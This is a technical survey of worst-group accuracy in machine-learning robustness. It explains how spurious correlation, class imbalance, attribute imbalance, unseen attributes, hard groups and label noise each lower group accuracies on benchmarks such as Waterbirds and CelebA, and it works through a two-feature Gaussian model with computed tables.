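# Separating spurious correlation from attribute and class imbalance in worst-group accuracy

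## Worst-group accuracy and what can lower it

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the groups into which its test examples are divided. Researchers use it mostly to check whether a classifier has learned a shortcut, a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data but won't reliably do so elsewhere. But WGA can also be low for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

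### Labels, attributes and groups

The most widely used example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to predict the *label*, which is whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The background is an *attribute*, a property of the input other than its label. The bird is the *core feature*, the part of the input that indicates the label in both training and testing. A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one attribute value, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups.

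In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. This gives 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The two large groups, where background and bird agree, are the *aligned* groups, and the two small ones are the *conflicting* groups. Some papers mislabel the groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. The original paper shows that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land.

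Write $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ for the accuracy of a classifier $f$ on the test examples of group $g$. Then

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f).$$

Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a classifier can fail on a small group with little effect on the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a classifier that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy on data with the same proportions. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of such data, but its WGA would be zero.

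Real classifiers are less extreme, but the gap is still large. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. The network had fitted all four groups perfectly in training, so the failure appeared only on new images. To measure it precisely, they had to put half the test birds of each kind on each background, unlike in the training set. They then weighted the group accuracies by the training proportions to obtain the average.

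### The worst-case objective

The same paper turned the worst group into a training goal. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the classifier is confidently wrong, and the *risk* of a classifier on a group is its expected loss there. Suppose the designer knows which groups will occur after deployment but not in what proportions. A change of this kind between training and test is a *subpopulation shift*. A cautious designer will want the classifier whose risk is smallest under the least favourable mixture of groups. Now the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. The least favourable mixture therefore puts all its weight on one group, and the goal becomes

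$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the classifier, $\ell$ for the loss, and $P_g$ for the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in group $g$.

WGA applies this idea to accuracy instead of loss. A classifier with a true WGA of 85% will be at least 85% accurate however the proportions of those groups change. This guarantee covers only changes in the proportions, so it does not apply to new kinds of images, such as a bird in the snow.

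WGA is a criterion for shifting proportions, but it became the standard test for shortcuts because of how Sagawa and colleagues used it. They chose their groups with a *spurious correlation* in mind, an attribute that predicts the label in training but not at test. They expected a model that had learned the correlation to do badly on groups where it fails, which would lower WGA. They also supplied three datasets with marked groups, which later researchers reused. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) remark in *Change is Hard* that the field has long treated WGA as the gold standard for subpopulation shift, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) calls it the most common metric for robustness to spurious correlations.

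Sagawa and colleagues reasoned that learning a shortcut leads to low WGA, which is sound. The survey goes too far in claiming that WGA will be high if the model does not exploit spurious attributes. A classifier that answers "landbird" to every image in Waterbirds ignores the background and is right on 76.8% of data with the training proportions, but its WGA is zero.

### The other datasets

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the attribute is the person's sex. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond, but only 2% of the men are. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The label is whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Because of the way crowdworkers wrote the sentences, 76% of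 the training pairs with one of these words are contradictions.

CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the label is whether the scan shows no illness, and the attribute combines the patient's race (White, Black or Other) with the patient's sex. That makes twelve groups. Of the 167,093 training scans, the largest group has 51,606 and the smallest has 506.

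For the other three datasets, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give the following training counts.

| Dataset | Label | Examples with one attribute value | Examples with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | 56 on land | 1,057 on water |
| CelebA | not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |
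| CelebA | blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | 57,498 without negation | 11,158 with negation |
| MultiNLI | entailment | 67,376 without negation | 1,521 with negation |
| MultiNLI | neutral | 66,630 without negation | 1,992 with negation |

Accuracy measured on a small group is noisy. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so each photograph accounts for more than half a percentage point of that group's accuracy. When that accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 3.7 points, so a two-point gain may be due to chance.

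### What can lower the number

Yang and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms that can lower worst-group accuracy, of which spurious correlation is the most familiar. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that were supposed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied instead on metal tokens in the scans, which differed between hospitals.

*Class imbalance* means that some label is rare in the training data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions skin-cancer diagnosis, where benign cases greatly outnumber malignant ones. A classifier trained on such data will tend to predict "benign" for ambiguous cases, which lowers its accuracy on malignant cases whatever their other properties.

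In *attribute imbalance*, an attribute value is rare, but it need not predict the label. Suppose a hospital's archive holds few scans of Black women, and illness is as common among them as among its other patients. There is no shortcut to learn, but the classifier has few examples from which to learn what illness looks like in those scans.

The remaining mechanism is the *unseen attribute*, a value that occurs at test but never in training; the literature calls coping with it attribute generalization. An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues provides a striking example, although they ran it for another purpose. They trained one network on their own rebuilt version of Waterbirds, with the usual 95% match between bird and background. They trained a second on the same birds against plain grey. On ordinary Waterbirds test images the first network had a WGA of 73.8% and the second 75.2%. The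 scores are nearly the same, yet the second network had never seen a labelled bird on water or on land, so it could not have picked up the correlation from its training images. (Both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and some association between water and waterbirds might have come from there.)

These mechanisms can operate together. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, and land backgrounds outnumber water backgrounds by nearly as much. An image of a waterbird on land has both the rarer label and the misleading background. Idrissi and colleagues found large class imbalance in three of the four benchmarks they examined, all but MultiNLI, so they called for a closer look at the benchmarks.

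Worst-group accuracy can also be low for reasons other than these four mechanisms. A group may simply be harder to classify. A brown bird in a forest, for example, is difficult to make out however many such pictures the training set contains. A group may also contain wrong labels. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to have incorrect labels, and Yang and colleagues leave mislabelling out of their analysis. If a tenth of the test labels in a group are wrong, a classifier that recognises every bird correctly will score 90% on that group, and a method that raises the score further does not make the classifier better at recognising birds.

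### The training methods

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, minimizes the average loss over all training examples. Each example counts equally, so the large groups dominate the average. ERM requires labels but no knowledge of attributes.

*Class balancing* makes every class count equally. LaBonte and colleagues distinguish three methods: discarding examples from the larger classes, sampling the smaller classes more often, and multiplying the loss on the smaller classes. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves 1,113 birds in each class. Class balancing requires only class labels and doesn't change the makeup of each class, so 95% of the birds are still on their usual background.

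*Group balancing* applies the same techniques to groups, so it requires the attribute of every training example. Discarding images until every group has 56, the number of waterbirds on land, leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

*GroupDRO*, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, also weights groups, but by their loss rather than their size. During training, it raises the weights of the groups with the highest current loss and scales each update of the network by the weight of the example's group. A large group that is hard to learn can thus receive more weight than a small, easy one. The method needs strong regularization or early stopping, because a network that fits every training example perfectly has no high-loss group to emphasize.

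*Last-layer retraining*, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the earlier layers of an ERM-trained network and replaces the final layer with one fitted on a small set in which all groups are the same size. Only this small set needs attribute annotations. The rationale is that ERM often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues' network with a WGA of 73.8% reached 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, so it could evidently recognise the birds.

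### What did the correction correct?

If group balancing raises WGA on Waterbirds by fifteen points, the gain alone does not establish that the classifier has stopped depending on the background. Balancing stops the background from predicting the bird, but it also makes waterbirds as common as landbirds and water backgrounds as common as land backgrounds. If the old classifier failed mainly because waterbirds were rare, the new one could score much better with no change in its *reliance* on the background, meaning how far its prediction changes when only the background changes. The same uncertainty applies to GroupDRO and last-layer retraining, since they also shift weight towards rare labels and rare attribute values along with the conflicting groups.

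Last-layer retraining can change WGA without changing the layers beneath. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) points out that WGA evaluates a trained predictor and does not characterize how those layers would behave under a newly fitted final layer. A retrained last layer may give the background less weight, but the features that encode the background remain.

A method that performs best on one benchmark may not work well on others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published worst-group results across datasets and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by contexts such as grass, rock and dim light. By Yang and colleagues' classification, NICO++ contains rare labels, rare attributes and unseen attributes, but no marked spurious correlation. The results may differ partly because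 improving WGA on each benchmark requires fixing different problems. When a method raises WGA, an evaluator therefore still has to find out which of these problems it fixed.

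## The four mechanisms defined

An evaluator needs definitions that keep the problems apart to find out which one a correction fixed. Yang and colleagues derive four definitions from a single formula, which splits the probability of a label into factors for the core feature, the attribute and the label's frequency. The formula cleanly separates class imbalance from the three mechanisms that involve attributes, but it separates those three from one another less well.

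### The factorization

The formula comes from work on datasets with many rare classes. In *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) used it to argue that balancing the classes leaves the attributes within each class as imbalanced as before.

Suppose that a core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$ together fully describe an input $x$. In Waterbirds these are the bird and the background. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a label $y$:

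$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}},a\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}},a)}\,P(y).$$

By the chain rule of probability, the numerator equals $P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)\,P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ and the denominator equals $P(x_{\text{core}})\,P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$. Regrouping yields

$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core term}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute term}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class term}}.$$

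The core term measures how strongly the bird itself indicates the label. The attribute term is above 1 if the background is more common with this label than among all birds of the same appearance, and below 1 if it is less common. The class term is the label's share of the data. Yang and colleagues assume that the core feature indicates the label equally well in training and testing, so they look for sources of error only in the other two terms.

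The terms are not quite independent, however. Both denominators average over the labels, so they change whenever the class proportions change. In the Waterbirds training set, a water background is 3.7 times as common among waterbirds as among all images. Class balancing lowers that figure to 1.9 without putting a single bird on a different background. Comparing two labels removes the difficulty, because the denominators cancel:

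$$\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y'\mid x)}=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y')}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid y',x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(y)}{P(y')}.$$

If a blurred bird on a land background looks equally like a waterbird and a landbird, its core ratio is 1. This example assumes that the background depends only on the label. Land backgrounds are 19 times rarer among waterbirds than among landbirds, and there are 0.30 waterbirds for every landbird. The odds that the bird is a waterbird are therefore 1 × 1/19 × 0.30 = 0.016, a probability of 1.6%. Both the correlation and the class imbalance lower this probability, but the correlation lowers it more. The probability would be 5% with the same correlation and equal classes, and 23% with the same class imbalance and no correlation.

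### The four conditions

Yang and colleagues define each mechanism by a condition on the training distribution and another on the test distribution. In the table, $a'$ and $y'$ stand for a different attribute value and a different label, and $\gg$ means "much greater than".

| Mechanism | In training | At test | Term affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg p(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$ | the two are equal | attribute |
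| Attribute imbalance | $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg p(a'\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ | the two are equal | attribute |
| Class imbalance | $p(y)\gg p(y')$ | the two are equal | class |
| Unseen attribute | $p(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})=0$ | greater than 0 | attribute |

Under this definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the test distribution as well as the training data. In statistics, "spurious" usually means not causal, but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a correlation can still be stable and useful. Tide height and the brightness of the night, for example, are correlated because both depend on the moon, so each can predict the other for a long time. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world, such as that between waterbirds and water, from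 those that data collection creates, such as a signature that appears by chance on pictures of one kind of bird. The origin doesn't matter in Yang and colleagues' definition. The correlation between bird and background in Waterbirds is spurious because the test set spreads the birds evenly over the backgrounds. A developer who expected to deploy the classifier only where waterbirds stay on the water would have no reason to remove the correlation.

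### Rare attributes and predictive attributes

Spurious correlation and attribute imbalance both appear under the attribute term, but they are different properties of a dataset. Imagine two archives of 1,000 chest scans, each from two scanners. In archive A, one scanner is rare:

| Archive A | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy | 450 | 50 |

In archive B, the scanners are equally common:

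| Archive B | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 |

Scanner 2 supplies only a tenth of archive A, but half of each scanner's patients are ill, so knowing the scanner doesn't help predict illness. In archive B, neither scanner is rare, and a classifier could reach 90% accuracy from the scanner alone.

If the scanner has no other connection with what illness looks like, the attribute term for the label "ill" in archive B is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for scanner 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for scanner 2. Archive A satisfies the condition for attribute imbalance, but its attribute term is neutral, with a value of 0.9/0.9 = 1 for scanner 1 and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for scanner 2.

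This is a problem for the taxonomy. Yang and colleagues conclude from their condition that a rare attribute value lowers the classifier's confidence in the label. Archive A is a counterexample because, as they themselves note, attributes independent of the label drop out of the attribute term. The example that Tang and colleagues give is sounder. A brown dove gets a lower probability of being a dove if brown feathers are rarer among doves than among other feathered animals. But colour then predicts the label, so this is an example of correlation.

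Scanner 2 can still cause errors in archive A because the classifier has only 50 ill patients from that machine to learn from. With a million scans in the same proportions, it would have 50,000 such patients, and the difficulty might well disappear. The factorization does not capture this effect because it describes the exact probabilities in the training distribution, while a rare attribute causes errors by making some of those probabilities hard to estimate. It is therefore better to define attribute imbalance by rarity alone, as *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) does.

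The formula also fits the unseen attribute poorly. If a value never occurs in training, the numerator and denominator of the attribute term are both zero, and the term is undefined. If the value is missing only from some labels, the term is zero for those labels, so the attribute rules them out completely, which is an extreme correlation. Yang and colleagues' version of NICO++ is an example of the second case. They removed from training every combination of context and object with fewer than 75 images, so a given object may never appear on rock although other objects do. The groups that are new at test time therefore have contexts that already appeared in training with other objects.

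### When the core feature settles the label

Taken literally, the definition of spurious correlation implies that neither CelebA nor Waterbirds contains one. The definition compares how common an attribute is with and without knowledge of the label, *given the core feature*. In many benchmarks, the core feature determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the hair in a CelebA photograph determines whether the person is blond, and the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds. Once the core feature is known, the label adds no information about the attribute, so the attribute term equals 1.

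Networks trained on these datasets still use the attribute. Puli and colleagues reproduced the effect with a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples, each with 300 input numbers. One number equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label in 90% of examples and was ten times as large. The rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy fell below 40% on a test set where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of examples. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was correct and about 30% on those where it was wrong. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorized noise to fit the others.

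They trace this to the kind of solution that ordinary training tends to find. Among all linear classifiers that separate the training data, gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the one with the widest margin, which is the one that classifies every example correctly by a fixed amount with the smallest weights. A shortcut feature with large values needs only a small weight, so a classifier that relies on it can have smaller weights than one that relies on the perfect feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had already found two sources of such failures in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. They proved that in simple tasks free of both, linear classifiers do not use the spurious feature.

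The easiest repair is to drop the core feature from the condition and call an attribute spuriously correlated with the label if $p(a\mid y)$ differs from $p(a)$ in training but not at test. Yang and colleagues do this in practice, since their score for the correlation depends only on attributes and labels. The repaired condition is reasonable because a real network recognizes the bird imperfectly, as in the blurred bird example, so the background is informative to it even when it would be redundant for a perfect observer. The condition still describes only the data, and a network may not use a correlation that satisfies it.

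### Why the mechanisms occur together

The proportions in a table with two labels and two attribute values have three degrees of freedom: the share of one label, the share of one attribute value, and the strength of the association between label and attribute. Class imbalance means the labels have unequal shares, attribute imbalance means the attribute values have unequal shares, and spurious correlation means the label and attribute are associated. Data that nobody has balanced rarely has only one of the three.

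A strong, symmetric correlation can also turn class imbalance into attribute imbalance. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and 95% of each bird type appears on the matching background, so the share of water backgrounds is 0.232 × 0.95 + 0.768 × 0.05, or 25.9%. As the match rate approaches 100%, the attribute's share approaches the label's. CelebA's class imbalance doesn't carry over to gender in this way because the correlation is asymmetric. Women make up 94% of the blond people but only about half of everyone else, so they are 58% of the dataset overall.

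Yang and colleagues assign the mechanisms as follows.

| Dataset | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CelebA | yes | no | yes | no |
| MultiNLI | no | yes | no | no |
| CheXpert | no | yes | yes | no |
| NICO++ | no | yes | yes | yes |

The entry for MultiNLI is hard to accept. Only 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, so the attribute is rare, but 76% of those pairs are contradictions, against 30% of the rest. Yang and colleagues themselves describe negation as highly correlated with contradiction. Their choice makes sense only as a judgement of which mechanism dominates, because most pairs have no negation word and so the attribute is usually little help in predicting the label. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) nearly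 reverses the assignments, presenting CelebA as a dataset for studying attribute imbalance and the negation words in MultiNLI as a spurious association. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes subpopulation shift simply as the presence of spurious features correlated with the label, without separating the mechanisms.

Pan and colleagues avoid such disputes by replacing the categories with numbers. For binary labels and attributes, they describe a training set by the share of positive labels and by how often each attribute matches the label, measured separately among positive and negative examples. If scanner 1 counts as matching "ill", these two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in archive A, and 0.9 and 0.9 in archive B. When the two add up to 1, the attribute does not predict the label, even if one of its values is rare. Their model also includes a number for how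 easily a classifier can read each attribute from the input. The factorization has no such number, although the size of the shortcut mattered a great deal in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

### Other ways to divide the problem

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) give the closest alternative, which is slightly older, in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They treat the label as one attribute among many and assume that only the proportions of attribute combinations change between training and test. They distinguish spurious correlation, *low-data drift* (some value is much rarer in training than at test) and *unseen data shift*, the special case in which that value is absent from training. Their definition of rarity does not mention the label, so it works for archive A. For unseen values, they also require training to include at least two other values of the attribute, because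 a model needs that variation to learn that the attribute is irrelevant.

Wiles and colleagues vary training set size and label noise as separate conditions. Size is a serious omission from the factorization, which contains proportions but no counts and is therefore the same for 50 scans in a thousand as for 50,000 in a million. Wiles and colleagues, however, have no separate category for class imbalance. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) keeps their three shifts and examines what happens when several occur at once.

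*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead distinguishes changes in the inputs (X-shifts) from changes in the relation between inputs and labels (Y|X-shifts), and studies both in tables of census and traffic data. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points on 169 pairs of training and test populations, and Y|X-shifts accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of these pairs. For example, a model trained on Californian census data to predict income was 81.7% accurate in California but 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for the ability to speak English reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1.

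The core feature was incomplete in that example. Yang and colleagues assume a core feature that works equally well everywhere, so their four mechanisms don't cover this kind of failure. Reweighting Californians could not supply the missing column. Liu and colleagues think the problem is less common with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person would need to assign the label.

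The division into X-shifts and Y|X-shifts is too coarse to replace the four mechanisms, though. Moving birds to other backgrounds changes only the inputs if the bird is always clear, but it also changes the probability of the label given the image if some birds are blurred. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) notes that subpopulation shift need not fit either of the standard assumptions, covariate shift (the label given the input stays fixed) or label shift (the input given the label stays fixed).

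Causal accounts concern how the attribute and the label came to be associated. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) study a correction that weights each example by $P(y)P(a)/P(y,a)$. This makes the attribute and label independent but keeps the overall share of each label and attribute value. On Waterbirds, it would raise waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 17% of the data while keeping waterbirds at 23% overall. Making all groups the same size would also remove the class and attribute imbalances.

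They prove that training on such data gives a classifier that is optimal at test time whatever the correlation between label and attribute, if two conditions hold in the original data. Within each label, the core feature must be independent of the attribute. Within each attribute value, everything else in the image must be independent of the label and the core feature. These conditions are plausible when the label determines the core feature, as a digit determines the strokes used to draw it, and the attribute is associated with the label only through an outside cause.

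Schrouff and colleagues tested this on a task of sorting handwritten digits into low and high, where each image had a band of red or blue noise whose colour was correlated with the answer. On test images without the correlation, balancing raised WGA from 38% to 84%. When they added a green cross that was also correlated with the digit, and balanced only for the band, WGA was 56%. Counting labels and band colours cannot reveal the cross. In another version, the colour of the band depended jointly on the digit and the attribute, and WGA was zero even after balancing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their benchmark. It considers one attribute at a time, but reducing a model's reliance on one attribute can increase its reliance on another.

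Balancing can also fail when the features determine the label, as when a review's text leads readers to rate it helpful. Selecting examples by rating and attribute then creates a new dependence between the attribute and the words that influence the rating. On Amazon reviews with an artificial marker, balancing made accuracy almost the same with and without the correlation, but that accuracy was only about 58%.

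Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, use causal reasoning about medical images to distinguish three ways patient groups can differ. In a *prevalence* disparity, the disease is more common in one group's data. In a *presentation* disparity, the same disease looks different between groups, for instance because one region refers its patients for ultrasound later. In an *annotation* disparity, similar patients receive different labels, for example if software extracts diagnoses more reliably from English reports than from Spanish ones.

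A prevalence disparity is a correlation between attribute and label, so it belongs under the attribute term. Jones and colleagues argue that the observed data alone cannot determine whether a model should use such a correlation, and that someone has to know how the data arose. Age predicts Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and a model should use it because the association will persist in the clinic. A model should not use race to predict skin cancer if the two are correlated in a dataset only because some patients could not get to a dermatologist.

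Presentation and annotation disparities fall outside the four mechanisms because they concern what the core feature looks like and whether the labels are correct. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) studies only spurious correlations, but it names differences in manifestation and annotation as other sources of bias that need study.

### Hard groups and wrong labels

Even the best possible classifier can be less accurate on one group than on another. Suppose a scan implies a 95% risk of illness. A classifier that labels such scans "ill" will be right 95% of the time. If another scan implies a 60% risk, no classifier can be right more than 60% of the time on scans like it. A group with more borderline patients will therefore have lower accuracy, regardless of how many of its members are in the training set or how little the classifier relies on group membership. *Understanding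 challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when groups differ in their data, a model that is optimal for every group will generally not be equally accurate on all of them.

A hard group sets a ceiling on WGA. Because such a group's loss stays high, GroupDRO may keep emphasizing it after no further improvement is possible. The ceiling is hard to observe directly, but an evaluator can check whether simpler explanations suffice. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a classifier for enlarged hearts and found that differences in how common the condition was could not alone explain the gaps between automatically discovered subgroups. In one subgroup, the classifier caught 98.4% of enlarged hearts but also flagged 98.3% of normal ones. That pattern is more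 consistent with a classifier that treats subgroup membership as a sign of disease than with a hard group.

Wrong labels in the training data can harm one group more than others. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, took medical image datasets divided into two groups by age, sex, race or skin type, and relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on correct labels. The damage depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart, measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the AUC was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the AUC rose. A model that can distinguish the groups learns a separate, mistaken rule for the mislabelled one.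 Otherwise it has to apply one rule to everyone, and the other group's correct labels keep that rule roughly right.

This kind of noise looks like a spurious correlation in a table of counts. If half of the patients in each group are ill, the mislabelling means that 37.5% of one group and 50% of the other are recorded as ill, so group membership predicts the label. Group balancing would equalize the counts, but a fifth of the patients recorded as healthy in the affected group would still be ill. Jones and colleagues suggest relabelling the data under one consistent policy. The test labels may need relabelling too, because if they contain the same errors, a model would score better by reproducing them.

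## How each mechanism shows in the accuracy of each group

An evaluator usually has to infer the mechanism from a table of group accuracies. This requires knowing how each mechanism alone affects the four accuracies. These effects can rarely be separated in real datasets, because the mechanisms tend to occur together, but they can be separated in a simple mathematical model.

### A classifier with two features

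*On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) analysed such a model for classes of equal size. Pan and colleagues extended the analysis to any mixture of groups to work out which groups need more data. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a landbird and −1 for a waterbird, and let the attribute $a$ be +1 for a land background and −1 for a water background. The product $ya$ is then +1 in the aligned groups and −1 in the conflicting ones.

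The classifier receives two features for each image. The core feature $z_1$ is normally distributed with mean $y\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, and the attribute feature $z_2$ is normally distributed with mean $a\mu_2$ and covariance $\Sigma_2$. The *separability* of feature $z_n$, $m_n=\mu_n^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$, measures how easy it is to infer $y$ from $z_1$ or $a$ from $z_2$. If the feature is a single number, $m_n$ is the square of its mean divided by its variance.

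The classifier combines the features into a score, in which the attribute feature has relative weight $t$ and the bias is $b$:

$$s=\mu_1^\top\Sigma_1^{-1}z_1+t\,\mu_2^\top\Sigma_2^{-1}z_2+b.$$

It predicts "landbird" if $s$ is positive. Within group $(y,a)$, the score has mean $ym_1+a\,t\,m_2+b$ and variance $m_1+t^2m_2$. A prediction is correct when $ys$ is positive, and the mean of $ys$ is $m_1+ya\,t\,m_2+yb$. The accuracy is therefore

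$$\mathrm{Acc}_{y,a}=\Phi(z_{y,a}),\qquad z_{y,a}=\frac{m_1+ya\,t\,m_2+yb}{\sqrt{m_1+t^2m_2}},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A positive $t$ favours the aligned groups over the conflicting ones, and a positive $b$ favours landbirds over waterbirds. (The formula that Pan and colleagues print has the wrong signs for $y=-1$, and would put accuracy on waterbirds at 7.9% on balanced data. The equations that they solve for $t$ and $b$ have the right signs.)

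The best classifier has the highest average accuracy on data with the training proportions. Write $r_{y,a}$ for each group's share of the training data and $\varphi$ for the normal density. Setting the derivatives of the average accuracy to zero gives

$$\sum_{y,a} r_{y,a}\,\varphi(z_{y,a})\,y=0,\qquad t=\frac{\sum_{y,a} r_{y,a}\,\varphi(z_{y,a})\,ya}{\sum_{y,a} r_{y,a}\,\varphi(z_{y,a})}.$$

The quantity $r_{y,a}\,\varphi(z_{y,a})$ is proportional to the number of a group's examples at the decision boundary. At the best $b$, landbirds and waterbirds are equally common at the boundary. The best $t$ is the aligned share of the birds at the boundary minus the conflicting share.

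The accuracies below, and the contrasts derived from them, are original calculations. The accuracies come from solving these equations numerically with $m_1=m_2=2$ and testing on groups of equal size. Pan and colleagues use the same separabilities but report only the average accuracy over groups, which is 92.1% for balanced training data. These separabilities are realistic for at least one benchmark, a subset of CelebA, for which Pan and colleagues estimated 1.9 for the core feature and 2.0 for the attribute. For their rebuilt version of Waterbirds, they estimated 2.1 and 8.0, so the background is much easier to distinguish than the bird.

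### Each mechanism alone

In the table, the training shares and the accuracies both follow the order landbird on land, landbird on water, waterbird on land, waterbird on water.

| Training data | Shares (%) | $t$ | $b$ | Accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 | 92.1, 92.1, 92.1, 92.1 |
| Class imbalance, 9:1 | 45, 45, 5, 5 | 0 | 1.10 | 98.6, 98.6, 73.8, 73.8 |
| Spurious correlation, 90% aligned | 45, 5, 5, 45 | 0.39 | 0 | 96.7, 78.7, 78.7, 96.7 |
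| Attribute imbalance, 9:1 | 45, 5, 45, 5 | 0 | 0 | 92.1, 92.1, 92.1, 92.1 |
| Water backgrounds absent | 50, 0, 50, 0 | 0 | 0 | 92.1, 92.1, 92.1, 92.1 |

With pure class imbalance, the background contains no information about the bird, so the best classifier ignores it. Its bias is half the natural logarithm of 9, which makes it predict "landbird" for unclear images. This lowers accuracy equally in both waterbird groups. Moving the decision threshold back to the middle would fully correct the problem. Menon, Rawat and Kumar propose this remedy for large networks in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*.

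With a pure spurious correlation, the errors fall on the two conflicting groups instead. WGA is 78.7%, higher than the 73.8% under class imbalance, even though only the classifier trained on the spurious correlation uses a shortcut. Accuracy on the conflicting groups falls quickly as the correlation approaches certainty, from 87.1% when 75% of the birds are on the matching background to 70.9% at 95% and 55.8% at 99%. Accuracy on the aligned groups stays at or below 98% throughout, so the shortcut lowers accuracy on the conflicting groups far more than it raises accuracy on the aligned groups.

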